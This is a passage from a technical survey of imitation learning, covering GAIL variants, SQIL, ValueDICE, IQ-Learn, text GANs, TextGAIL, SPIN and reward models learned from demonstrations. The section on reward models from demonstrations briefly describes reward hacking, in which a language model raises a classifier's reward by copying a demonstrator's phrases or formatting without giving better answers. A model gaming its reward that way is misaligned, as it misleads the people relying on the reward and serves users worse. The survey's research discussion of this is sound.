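where $\text{sigmoid}(h)$ is simply $D$. At the junction with the 50% learner, it gives 0.49 for left and 0.006 for right, compared with 1.03 and 0.18 for GAIL. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it is almost zero for steps that are clearly the learner's. Chirra and colleagues think that GAIL's formula makes training noisy by still paying noticeable amounts for nearly random behaviour. The new formula is never negative either, so in principle it still favours long episodes.

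It scored 12.5% higher than GAIL on Space Invaders, and it also did well on two other arcade games and five simulated robots that were not used in the search. But its lead depends on the regulariser. The table gives average scores over the three arcade games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

| Regulariser | Searched-for formula | GAIL's formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
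| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator's output | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the study by Orsini and colleagues, gives GAIL its worst result here, so advice based on tests with simulated robots may not hold for other kinds of task. The demonstrations all came from trained agents, and nobody has yet shown that the new formula helps with human demonstrations.

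A recent robot benchmark shows that the discriminator's accuracy reveals little about the reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL to play Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board to knock a ball into the other's goal. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, close to the 50% it should in theory approach as the learner comes to match the expert. Yet the learner mostly drifted to the middle of the board and often put its peg into its own goal.

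To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took expert steps and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The logit rose steadily as the peg came closer, as it should, but only from 0.00 to 0.09. GAIL's formula converts those logits to rewards between 0.69 and 0.74, so the reward for staying near the ball was barely higher than for being anywhere else.

The cause is uncertain. The expert moved at up to 0.2 metres a second, while the learner could command 1.0 and did so on almost every step. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. But a discriminator that fully used this difference should have been right far more than 60% of the time, so its low accuracy probably reflects weak training rather than close imitation. They also froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's steps exceeded 75%, a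 common kind of precaution against overfitting that may have kept it weak. The result comes from a single trained policy, and a run with the same speed limit for expert and learner would help settle the question.

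## 2019 to 2022: learning a value function directly from the comparison

Adversarial imitation usually trains a discriminator, a learner and a network that estimates the learner's long-run values together. Each network's target moves whenever another network changes, which makes training hard to balance. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed methods that drop the discriminator and learn a value function directly, since a value function already implies a reward.

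### From a Q-function to a reward

Recall that a policy's Q-values determine the one-step reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

This also works in reverse. Take any function $Q$ and use the right-hand side to define a reward. The discounted sum of these rewards along a rollout is, on average,

$$Q(s_0,a_0) - \gamma Q(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\big[Q(s_1,a_1) - \gamma Q(s_2,a_2)\big] + \dots = Q(s_0,a_0)$$

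Everything after the first term cancels, so $Q$ is the expected return under the reward it defines. For a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions therefore correspond one to one. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the version with entropy. A method can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards.

The cancellation also removes the learner's rollouts from the problem. IRL compares the expert's average reward with the learner's. If the occupancy measures sum to 1, substituting the identity gives

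$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

where the learner's policy chooses $a'$ and $a_0$. Computing the right-hand side takes only the expert's transitions, some starting states and the learner's action probabilities. Nobody has to run the learner.

In maximum entropy problems, $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ replaces the next Q-value, and the implied reward is $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The best policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, so one network provides the reward, the value and the policy.

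### SQIL: 1 for the expert, 0 for the learner

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, did not learn a reward at all. They gave every expert transition a reward of 1 and every learner transition a reward of 0, then trained $Q$ on equal numbers of each. With $B$ for the buffer of the learner's rollouts, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'))^2\big]$$

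This pulls the implied reward towards 1 on the expert's steps and towards 0 on the learner's. An implied reward of 0 means that $Q(s,a) = \gamma V(s')$, so an action that leads back to a demonstrated state gets most of that state's value. In the closed-cabinet example, this raises the Q-value of opening the cabinet.

SQIL still compares expert and learner, because a step that both take gets a reward of 1 in the expert half of the data and 0 in the learner half. The step's average reward is $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_B)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_B$ are its densities in the expert data and the replay buffer. This is the output of the best possible discriminator trained with the buffer as negative examples. The average reward therefore becomes nearly the same for every step as the buffer comes to match the expert data, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the loss reaches its minimum.

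The main test of SQIL was a car-racing game played from images. The demonstrations began with the car facing along the track, but the learner's car began at a right angle to it. SQIL scored 375, behavioural cloning −45 and the expert 480. When the learner's car also began facing along the track, SQIL scored 704 and behavioural cloning 698. GAIL scored about as badly as a random policy even from this easier start, so its discriminator probably failed to learn from the images.

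A second experiment, on a lunar-landing game, tests directly how much the learner's own steps matter. The scores are success rates.

| Method | Start absent from the demonstrations | Same start as the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL with a random policy's steps in place of the learner's | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| SQIL with expert steps only | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| GAIL | 0.67 | 0.93 |
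| Behavioural cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |

SQIL gains almost nothing from the learner's own steps when the learner starts where the expert did. When the learner starts somewhere unfamiliar, SQIL without those steps is hardly better than cloning, and replacing them with steps from a random policy recovers less than half of the lost performance. These results are the best rates over any 100 consecutive training episodes, which overstates every method's performance, but the differences are large.

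### ValueDICE: matching without rollouts

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, wanted to fix DAC's mismatch between the buffer and the current learner. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's, which has the form

$$-D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = \min_r\; \log \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[e^{-r(s,a)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right]$$

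The best $r$ is $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ plus a constant, the same quantity as the optimal discriminator's logit. Only the last term needs the learner's rollouts. Substituting the identity without entropy turns that term into a Q-value at the start:

$$\max_\pi \min_Q\; \log \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[e^{-(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')])}\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

(Kostrikov and colleagues write this with a cost, the negative of $Q$.) The network $Q$ represents the sum of future logit rewards, and the policy improves by following the gradient of $Q$, without an explicit reward or a separate reinforcement-learning algorithm.

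In practice, they did collect rollouts. They mixed 10% buffer data into both sides of the comparison, so a learner that matches the expert still has a divergence of zero. DAC's buffer, by contrast, pushed such a learner past the expert. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object that the mixing changes the matching problem. Both claims can be true, because the mixing may change which compromise a learner settles on when it can't match the expert exactly.

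The tests of ValueDICE used the usual simulated robots, with ten training runs per method. With one demonstration, ValueDICE did as well as DAC or better on every robot except Walker. With ten demonstrations, it beat the other adversarial methods, but behavioural cloning also reached the expert's level.

ValueDICE still trains two networks against each other. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the policy maximises the same objective that $Q$ minimises. The logarithm outside the expectation also biases gradients estimated from small batches. Kostrikov and colleagues knew this and found the biased estimates good enough. But in the experiments in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy when trained on HalfCheetah demonstrations from several kinds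 of expert.

### IQ-Learn: solving for the policy in closed form

Garg and colleagues started from the same IRL objective as GAIL, with the learner's entropy included. For any given $Q$, the best policy is then $e^{Q-V}$, so no second network has to search for it. With a penalty on large squared rewards, the objective is

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

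where a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty. They prove that the exact problem, with finitely many states and actions, has a single solution. This doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find it. With continuous actions, the sum inside $V$ becomes intractable, so a policy network returns, but its updates move it towards $e^{Q-V}$ rather than against $Q$.

The first two terms have a surprisingly simple meaning. Along the expert's trajectories, the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ also cancels down to $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$. The two terms together are therefore

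$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[Q(s,a) - V(s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

which is the objective of behavioural cloning. Only the penalty connects the value of one state to the next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same observation and concludes that the penalty alone chooses among the many rewards that fit the expert's policy. The chosen reward is the one with the smallest penalty, which need not be the true one.

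IQ-Learn is also close to SQIL. Completing the square in $r - r^2/(4\alpha)$ gives a squared distance from $2\alpha$, so with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the objective pulls the expert's implied rewards towards 1. The online version also uses the learner's transitions, and on continuous tasks Garg and colleagues penalised the implied rewards on those transitions too, which pulls them towards 0. The remaining difference from SQIL is the term for the starting state. Reddy and colleagues had already tried a nearly identical objective in the lunar-landing experiment, where it succeeded 66% of the time from the unfamiliar start, compared with 89% for SQIL.

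On robots, IQ-Learn did far better than that result suggests. These are the average scores that Garg and colleagues report for a single demonstration:

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
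| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

With 20 demonstrations on Atari games, IQ-Learn scored 807 on Space Invaders against the expert's 823, but only 3,025 against 4,295 on BeamRider. The baselines need some caution, because Garg and colleagues' behavioural cloning baseline scored 1,345 on Hopper with ten demonstrations, far below the expert's 3,533, whereas cloning had reached the expert's level in the ValueDICE experiments.

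Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned a range of methods in one set-up and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial ones. *LS-IQ* (2023) found a reward bias in IQ-Learn and corrected its treatment of absorbing states, among other changes. *RAPID* (2025) used LS-IQ to train a drone to fly using a camera. Researchers have since applied IQ-Learn to language models, and Choudhury's InversePRM uses the identity to obtain step rewards for language-model agents.

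Garg and colleagues also compared the implied rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the game Pong. On Hopper, GAIL's rewards reached 0.90 and SQIL's 0.72. The Hopper correlations are between totals for whole episodes, so they are weak evidence about whether the reward for each step is right. A Hopper agent earns more reward the longer it stays upright, so even a reward that only counted steps would probably correlate well with the true total.

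### Matching rewards and matching values

Why should it matter whether a method compares rewards or values, if each determines the other? Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, answer this by treating imitation as a game. The learner picks a policy, and a discriminator picks the function whose average differs most between learner and expert. Such averages are called moments, and Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are an example. Swamy and colleagues bound how far the learner's return can fall below the expert's after $T$ steps if the learner plays the game to within an error of $\epsilon$:

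| What the discriminator compares | Learner must act in the environment | Expert must answer queries | Worst-case shortfall grows as | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along each one's own rollouts | Yes | No | $\epsilon T$ | GAIL, SQIL |
| Q-values of their actions in the expert's states | No | No | $\epsilon T^2$ | Behavioural cloning, ValueDICE |
| Q-values of their actions in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | $\epsilon H T$ | DAgger |

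$H$ is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from a mistake.

The extra factor of $T$ can be seen in an example where one wrong action at the first step sends the agent over a cliff, and it loses 1 at every step from then on. Take $T = 50$ and an average difference of $\epsilon = 0.01$. If the discriminator compares rewards along rollouts, a fall affects the comparison at all 50 steps, so the learner can fall in at most 1% of attempts, for an expected loss of up to 0.5. If it compares actions in the expert's states, a fall affects only the first step, so the learner can fall in up to half of all attempts. The expected loss can then reach 25, as in the worst case for behavioural cloning.

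To get the better bound, the learner has to search over whole sequences of actions. With four actions at each of ten steps, there are about a million sequences, but choosing separately at each of the expert's states means comparing only 40 options. A small $\epsilon$ is therefore harder to reach when matching rewards.

On this account, SQIL can deteriorate with further training because its rewards of 1 and 0 amount to a discriminator that never updates. Swamy and colleagues' method, AdRIL, changes the rewards as rollouts accumulate. In their robot simulations, it outperformed GAIL and avoided the collapse they saw in SQIL. But cloning also recovered the best policy once it had enough demonstrations, so these tasks were not a hard test of compounding errors.

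### What the offline versions lose

Offline training provides no negative examples from the states the learner itself visits. Without rollouts, ValueDICE's objective involves $Q$ only at starting states, at the expert's steps and at the states those steps lead to. If the learner drifts elsewhere, the data don't determine which action is best. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Rethinking ValueDice* that offline ValueDICE can reduce to behavioural cloning, and that cloning with weight decay also nearly matches the expert. They also found that ValueDICE fails on subsampled demonstrations, the kind on which GAIL had shown its largest lead over cloning.

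IQ-Learn's offline version is less fragile in that it can learn from few demonstrated steps. It reached the expert's score on Acrobot, a simple swinging-arm task, from one demonstration with only every 20th step kept. But it still has no data from states that only the learner reaches. Garg and colleagues use a 100-step problem to show what such data can add. Half the time, chance sends the agent to a state missing from the demonstration. Their clone scored 54 out of 100, while SQIL and online IQ-Learn, which could practise in that state, both scored 100.

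### A reward tied to one environment

The implied reward depends on where actions lead, because the formula subtracts the value of the next state. In the second reading of the junction example, both actions earn 0 and the expert prefers left because of what comes after it. The Q-values are $0.9 \times 2.44 = 2.20$ for left and 0 for right.

If the two places are swapped, an agent with the same goal should go right. But if we keep the old $Q$ and recompute the rewards from the new transitions, left earns $2.20 - 0 = 2.20$ and right earns $0 - 2.20 = -2.20$, so going left is still the better choice. This always happens, because the old policy is by construction optimal for whatever reward the old $Q$ implies in the new environment, so a saved Q-function carries over the expert's behaviour rather than its goal.

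Garg and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest fitting a separate reward model to the trained Q-function. That brings back one of the networks these methods removed, and the model would still learn whichever reward the penalty had selected. Work on transfer has instead returned to using data from more than one environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a reward inferred in one environment with recorded transitions from another to estimate the Q-function there. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues choose which environments the expert should demonstrate in next, and they needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

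## 2017 to 2024: first applications to text and language models

Text generation has simpler dynamics than robot control because each action just adds a token to the text. These dynamics never change, so a learned reward doesn't have to transfer to new ones, and the model can produce rollouts without a simulator. Even so, adversarial imitation did worse on text than on robots for several years. On text, it usually performed worse than behavioural cloning, which text researchers call maximum likelihood training.

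### Why text is hard for adversarial training

A model trained by behavioural cloning learns to continue human text, but when it generates text it has to continue its own. Text researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and they hoped to fix it with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had worked for images.

An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly so that the image looks more real. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, point out that slight changes make little sense for tokens, because a slightly changed word probably doesn't correspond to any other word. A text generator has to learn by trial and error instead, with thousands of words to choose from at each step. The discriminator also scores finished sequences, so all the choices in a sentence share one score.

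Text discriminators also quickly learn to tell expert text from learner text. Wu, Li and Yu (2020) note in *TextGAIL* that the usual classification loss then saturates. If $D$ is between 0.001 and 0.002 for every learner sentence, a good sentence gets hardly more reward than a bad one.

### SeqGAN: finishing the sentence many times

SeqGAN's generator was a small recurrent network, and its discriminator was a convolutional network that read complete sequences. To score a token in the middle of a sequence, Yu and colleagues had the generator finish the sequence $N$ times and averaged the discriminator's outputs:

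$$Q(y_{1:t-1},\, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big), \qquad Y^{(n)} \text{ begins with } y_{1:t}$$

Suppose the text so far is "put the mug in the". If four completions that continue with "cabinet" score 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the token "cabinet" gets their average, 0.6. This score is a Q-value rather than a one-step reward, because it estimates how real the finished text will look if the current generator writes the rest. Estimating it takes a lot of computation. With ten completions per position, a 20-token sequence needs 190 completions, since only the last token needs none.

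Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood, then alternated between improving it and retraining the discriminator with fresh generator samples as negatives. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved faster than the discriminator, whose signal gradually became misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator on new negatives after each short round of generator training. Pairing the same real sequences with several fresh sets of negatives improved the results further.

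For a controlled test, the SeqGAN paper used a randomly initialised network as the source of the "real" sequences, which made it possible to calculate how probable each generated sequence was under the true source. The score is the average negative log-probability, so lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, maximum-likelihood training 9.04 and random tokens 10.31. The paper also reports a test in which 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person had written each of 60 poems. The experts said yes for 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of those from maximum-likelihood training and 60% of the real ones.

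### The missing measure was diversity

The score on the artificial source measures only quality, so a generator that repeated one highly probable sequence would do extremely well. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters by changing the *temperature* of a likelihood-trained model without retraining it. The temperature $\alpha$ divides the model's raw scores for each token before they become probabilities, and a lower temperature favours tokens that are already likely. At $\alpha = 0.5$, probabilities of 70% and 30% for two possible tokens become 84% and 16%.

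They set the published scores of four adversarial methods on SeqGAN's artificial source beside those of a likelihood-trained model at three temperatures:

| Method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| A method based on IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 4.58 |

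At the lowest temperature the model writes practically the same sequence every time, so its winning score is meaningless. A fair comparison must measure quality at equal diversity. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. Likelihood training did better than the GANs over the whole range on real text, and only one much more complicated method matched it on the artificial source. To give the GANs a good chance, Caccia and colleagues had combined the useful parts of earlier text GANs and tried 300 settings, six times as many as for likelihood training.

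On news text, Caccia and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with real texts. Self-BLEU counts those that a model's outputs share with each other, so a high value means repetition. For five-word sequences, LeakGAN had a BLEU of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU of 0.51. A model trained by maximum likelihood and sampled at a temperature of 0.8 was better on both, at 0.32 and 0.41. BLEU is a crude measure, because sentences that make little sense can score as well as real news, as examples in the paper show. However, measures of whole-text quality led to the same ranking.

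Caccia and colleagues also saw the generator's entropy fall sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the reported progress may therefore have come from effectively lowering the temperature, which can be done with far less computation. The best adversarial runs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood pretraining, which suggests that they did well by staying near the likelihood solution. Exposure bias should have hurt likelihood training most on long texts, but likelihood training still beat adversarial training on them. They concluded that exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulty of training GANs on text.

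*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap with likelihood training. Its generated text was slightly more consistent as a whole than text from likelihood-trained models, but less consistent between neighbouring words. By then, likelihood training had produced much stronger models, such as the large pretrained model GPT-2.

### TextGAIL: a discriminator that has already read a lot

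Wu and colleagues asked whether pretraining could help the adversarial side as well. TextGAIL's generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and its discriminator was RoBERTa, a pretrained model of similar size that reads text but doesn't write it. The discriminator compares a human text and a generated text for the same prompt. If it gives them scores $h_r$ and $h_g$, the generator's reward is

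$$p_g = \frac{e^{h_g}}{e^{h_g} + e^{h_r}}$$

The reward is 0.5 when the two texts look equally human. This comparison sets a separate standard for each prompt, whereas an ordinary discriminator scores each text alone.

TextGAIL dropped SeqGAN's completions and gave each sequence a single reward. It trained the generator with PPO, which limits the size of each policy update. Human text with a constant reward made up 30% of the generator's training batch at first, and a smaller share later. This resembles SQIL's fixed reward for expert steps, and Wu and colleagues describe the effect as similar to mixing in likelihood training. They emptied the buffer after every round, so the negative examples always came from the current generator.

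They removed these parts one at a time on CommonGEN, where the task is to write a sentence that uses three given words. Higher is better in both columns. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats.

| Version | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 15.74 | 8.66 |
| TextGAIL | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| TextGAIL, discriminator not pretrained | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| TextGAIL, discriminator judges each text alone | 13.72 | 8.40 |

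TextGAIL's lead in BLEU is small, and removing either the pretraining or the paired comparison puts it behind. Removing PPO or the human text was far worse, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts human text) from 15 to over 100. Pretraining alone was not enough, since SeqGAN's method failed to converge with the pretrained models.

In human comparisons with 500 judgements per task, people preferred TextGAIL's story endings to those from likelihood training by 61% to 23%, and its CommonGEN sentences by 60% to 35%. Preferences did not differ significantly for image captions and news written without a prompt. A prompt probably helps because it gives the human and generated texts the same subject, which makes their quality easier to compare.

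Wu and colleagues also tested what the discriminator had learned by having it choose between a sensible and a wrong ending for short stories. It was right 79.1% of the time without training on this task. A discriminator without pretraining was right 51.2% of the time, close to chance, so the knowledge of what makes a sensible story came from pretraining. The generator trained against this weaker discriminator still wrote passable sentences. A newly trained classifier recognised TextGAIL's text 77% of the time, compared with 94% for text from likelihood training, so the imitation was far from complete.

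### SPIN: the language model as its own discriminator

By 2024, developers often followed supervised fine-tuning with training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses in which a person or a strong model has marked the better one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that builds similar pairs without a judge. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the better response and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the worse one.

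SPIN has no separate discriminator. Suppose that a function $f(x,y)$ gives high scores to demonstrations and low scores to responses from the current model $p_t$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The next model should raise this score without moving too far from $p_t$. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$$

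Solving for $f$ gives

$$f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. There is then no need to train a classifier first and a model afterwards. SPIN puts this formula into a classification loss and trains the new model on it directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-(f(x,y) - f(x,y'))}\right)\right]$$

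Here $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ is the old model's response. The comparison is like TextGAIL's, but the score is computed from the model's own probabilities, as is part of AIRL's discriminator. The score applies to the whole response and doesn't provide a separate reward for each step.

With exact training, the best $f$ is $\log(p_E/p_t)$, where $p_E$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, and so

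$$p_{t+1} \;\propto\; p_t \left(\frac{p_E}{p_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model asked how people commute in Southampton invents percentages, while the demonstration includes a statement that it has no current data. Suppose that 90% of demonstrations for such questions include this statement and 50% of the model's answers do. With $\lambda = 1$, one round takes the model to 90%. With $\lambda = 2$, it reaches 75% and approaches 90% over later rounds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it overshoots to 98.8%, returns to 50% in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two, like the learner in the three-lane example. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ as the model gets close to the demonstrations. Real training stops well short of an exact solution, which probably also limits overshooting.

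The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a set of 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same set. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and from 58.14 to 63.16 overall. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full set added less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN also scored higher than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4.

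From the second round on, Chen and colleagues combined new negatives from the latest model with those from the round before. Training for longer on the first round's negatives did not reach the second round's score, so they concluded that repeated rounds are necessary. This result is consistent with a benefit from on-policy negatives, but the second round also used twice as many generated responses, 100,000 instead of 50,000. A test with equal numbers of old and new negatives would separate the effect of newer negatives from the effect of having more of them.

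The gains shrank towards zero by the last round. In theory, SPIN stops improving when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations, because the two can no longer be told apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits performance. They describe the demonstrations as human, but an OpenAI chat model wrote these dialogues, so the limit here is matching that model's responses. Flat benchmark scores don't show that the model reached this limit, since training can also stall earlier. Later work on adversarial distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's responses, again used a separate discriminator.

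### Fine-tuning as IRL with one extra term

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took IQ-Learn to language models. IQ-Learn's objective is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the implied rewards, and they rewrote it so that the two parts are easy to see:

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\right]$$

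The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when $\lambda = 0$. The second is a *temporal-difference* term, named for linking the values of successive states. The expression being squared is the implied reward $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. If this reward is zero and $\gamma = 1$, an expert token to which the model gives a probability of 5% must lead to a state whose value is 3.0 lower than the current state's.

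The model's raw token scores serve as $Q$ and also determine $V$, so no extra network is needed. In supervised fine-tuning, adding the same number to all the scores in one state does not change the loss. In this method, doing so changes the state's value, so the loss links each prediction to later ones.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on summarisation, translation and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Without rollouts, the new objective improved task performance slightly over supervised fine-tuning, and improved diversity more. The gains were larger with small datasets and long outputs. On the smallest subsets of a summarisation dataset, supervised fine-tuning overfitted and got worse as training continued, while the new objective did not.

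In the same study, GAIL had to start from a likelihood-trained model and was very hard to stabilise on one of the two model families. IQ-Learn was much easier to train, and on the smallest model each update took only 4% longer than supervised fine-tuning. Generating rollouts for the online version took more than twice as long as the update.

Adding those rollouts improved diversity considerably but hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. They affected the learned reward more. Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the implied rewards over each generated response and used a correlation to measure how well the totals ranked responses by the task's own score, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

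| Task | Task's own score | IQ-Learn with rollouts | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising online posts | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | Correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Wulfmeier and colleagues found that rollouts were important for consistent correlations between learned reward and task score across the tasks. On-policy negatives therefore seem to matter more for learning a usable reward than for training a model that writes well. The correlation is weakest on GSM8K, where the score depends only on the final number. Like IQ-Learn's correlations on Hopper, these compare totals, so they provide little evidence about the rewards for individual tokens.

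### Reward models from demonstrations

Developers can use a separate reward model to keep optimising a language model after imitation, or to rank several responses. They usually fit the reward model to human preferences, which are noisy and expensive to collect. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, proposed using demonstrations instead. The language model's own responses serve as negatives, so no annotator is needed to produce more of them.

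Supervised fine-tuning minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the demonstrations to the model over whole responses, as well as over single tokens. Adversarial training with the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. The difference matters when the model can't match the demonstrations exactly. If half of them are short answers and half are detailed explanations, supervised fine-tuning heavily penalises a model that never produces one of the two, so training pushes the model to cover both and it may write poor mixtures. The reverse divergence penalises responses that the expert would not write, so the model may produce only one of the two styles.

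Sun and van der Schaar warn that the obvious reward model, a simple classifier trained on demonstrations and model responses, is open to *reward hacking*, in which the language model raises its reward without giving better answers. They propose a reward model tailored to the problem and test their approach on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets.

The choice of negatives affects how easily this can go wrong. Responses from a model before fine-tuning may ignore the question, so a classifier can tell them from the demonstrations without learning anything subtler. Using responses from a fine-tuned model removes that difference. But if the demonstrations come from another writer, the classifier can still recognise them by their formatting or favourite phrases, just as it could use the extra blocks in the robot experiment, and the model can copy those phrases without improving its answer.

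In their later review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) stress that reinforcement learning for alignment differs from its use in conventional tasks, so results from robots may not carry over.

### Is likelihood training enough?

With unlimited demonstrations, a flexible enough model and perfect optimisation, supervised fine-tuning reproduces the expert's distribution exactly. SPIN also stops improving once the model matches that distribution. A sceptic can therefore argue that when demonstrations are plentiful, comparing expert and learner behaviour adds computation and instability without improving the result. The text GAN results support this view, since likelihood training beat the GANs even on long texts, where it should have been weakest.

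The later results show that plentiful data does not always get a model to that point. SPIN gained five points from prompts in a dataset that its model had already trained on, while further supervised fine-tuning gained less than one. Wulfmeier and colleagues improved on supervised fine-tuning even with 285 million translation examples, although mainly at low temperatures. But their gain came from the temporal-difference term without any negatives, so it is stronger evidence for learning from token order than for using a discriminator. SPIN provides more direct evidence for comparing expert behaviour with the learner's, but only from one base model.

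On-policy training also had little chance to help with recovery from mistakes in these experiments. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a model writing a single response can only add tokens, so it can't take back a wrong one. They suggest giving language models actions that allow recovery, and cite SequenceMatch, an earlier IQ-Learn method with a special token for changing a previous choice. An agent in a household game already has such actions, since it can carry a cold mug back to the microwave.

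## 2024 and 2025: step rewards for language-model agents

An agent's mistakes lead to states that the expert's demonstrations may not cover, so anyone who trains an agent by comparing its steps with an expert's has to decide which states to sample the agent's steps from. StepAgent (2024) samples them only in states that the expert reached. InversePRM (2025) lets the agent play whole games and uses all of the agent's steps as negative examples.

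### StepAgent: one learner action in each expert state

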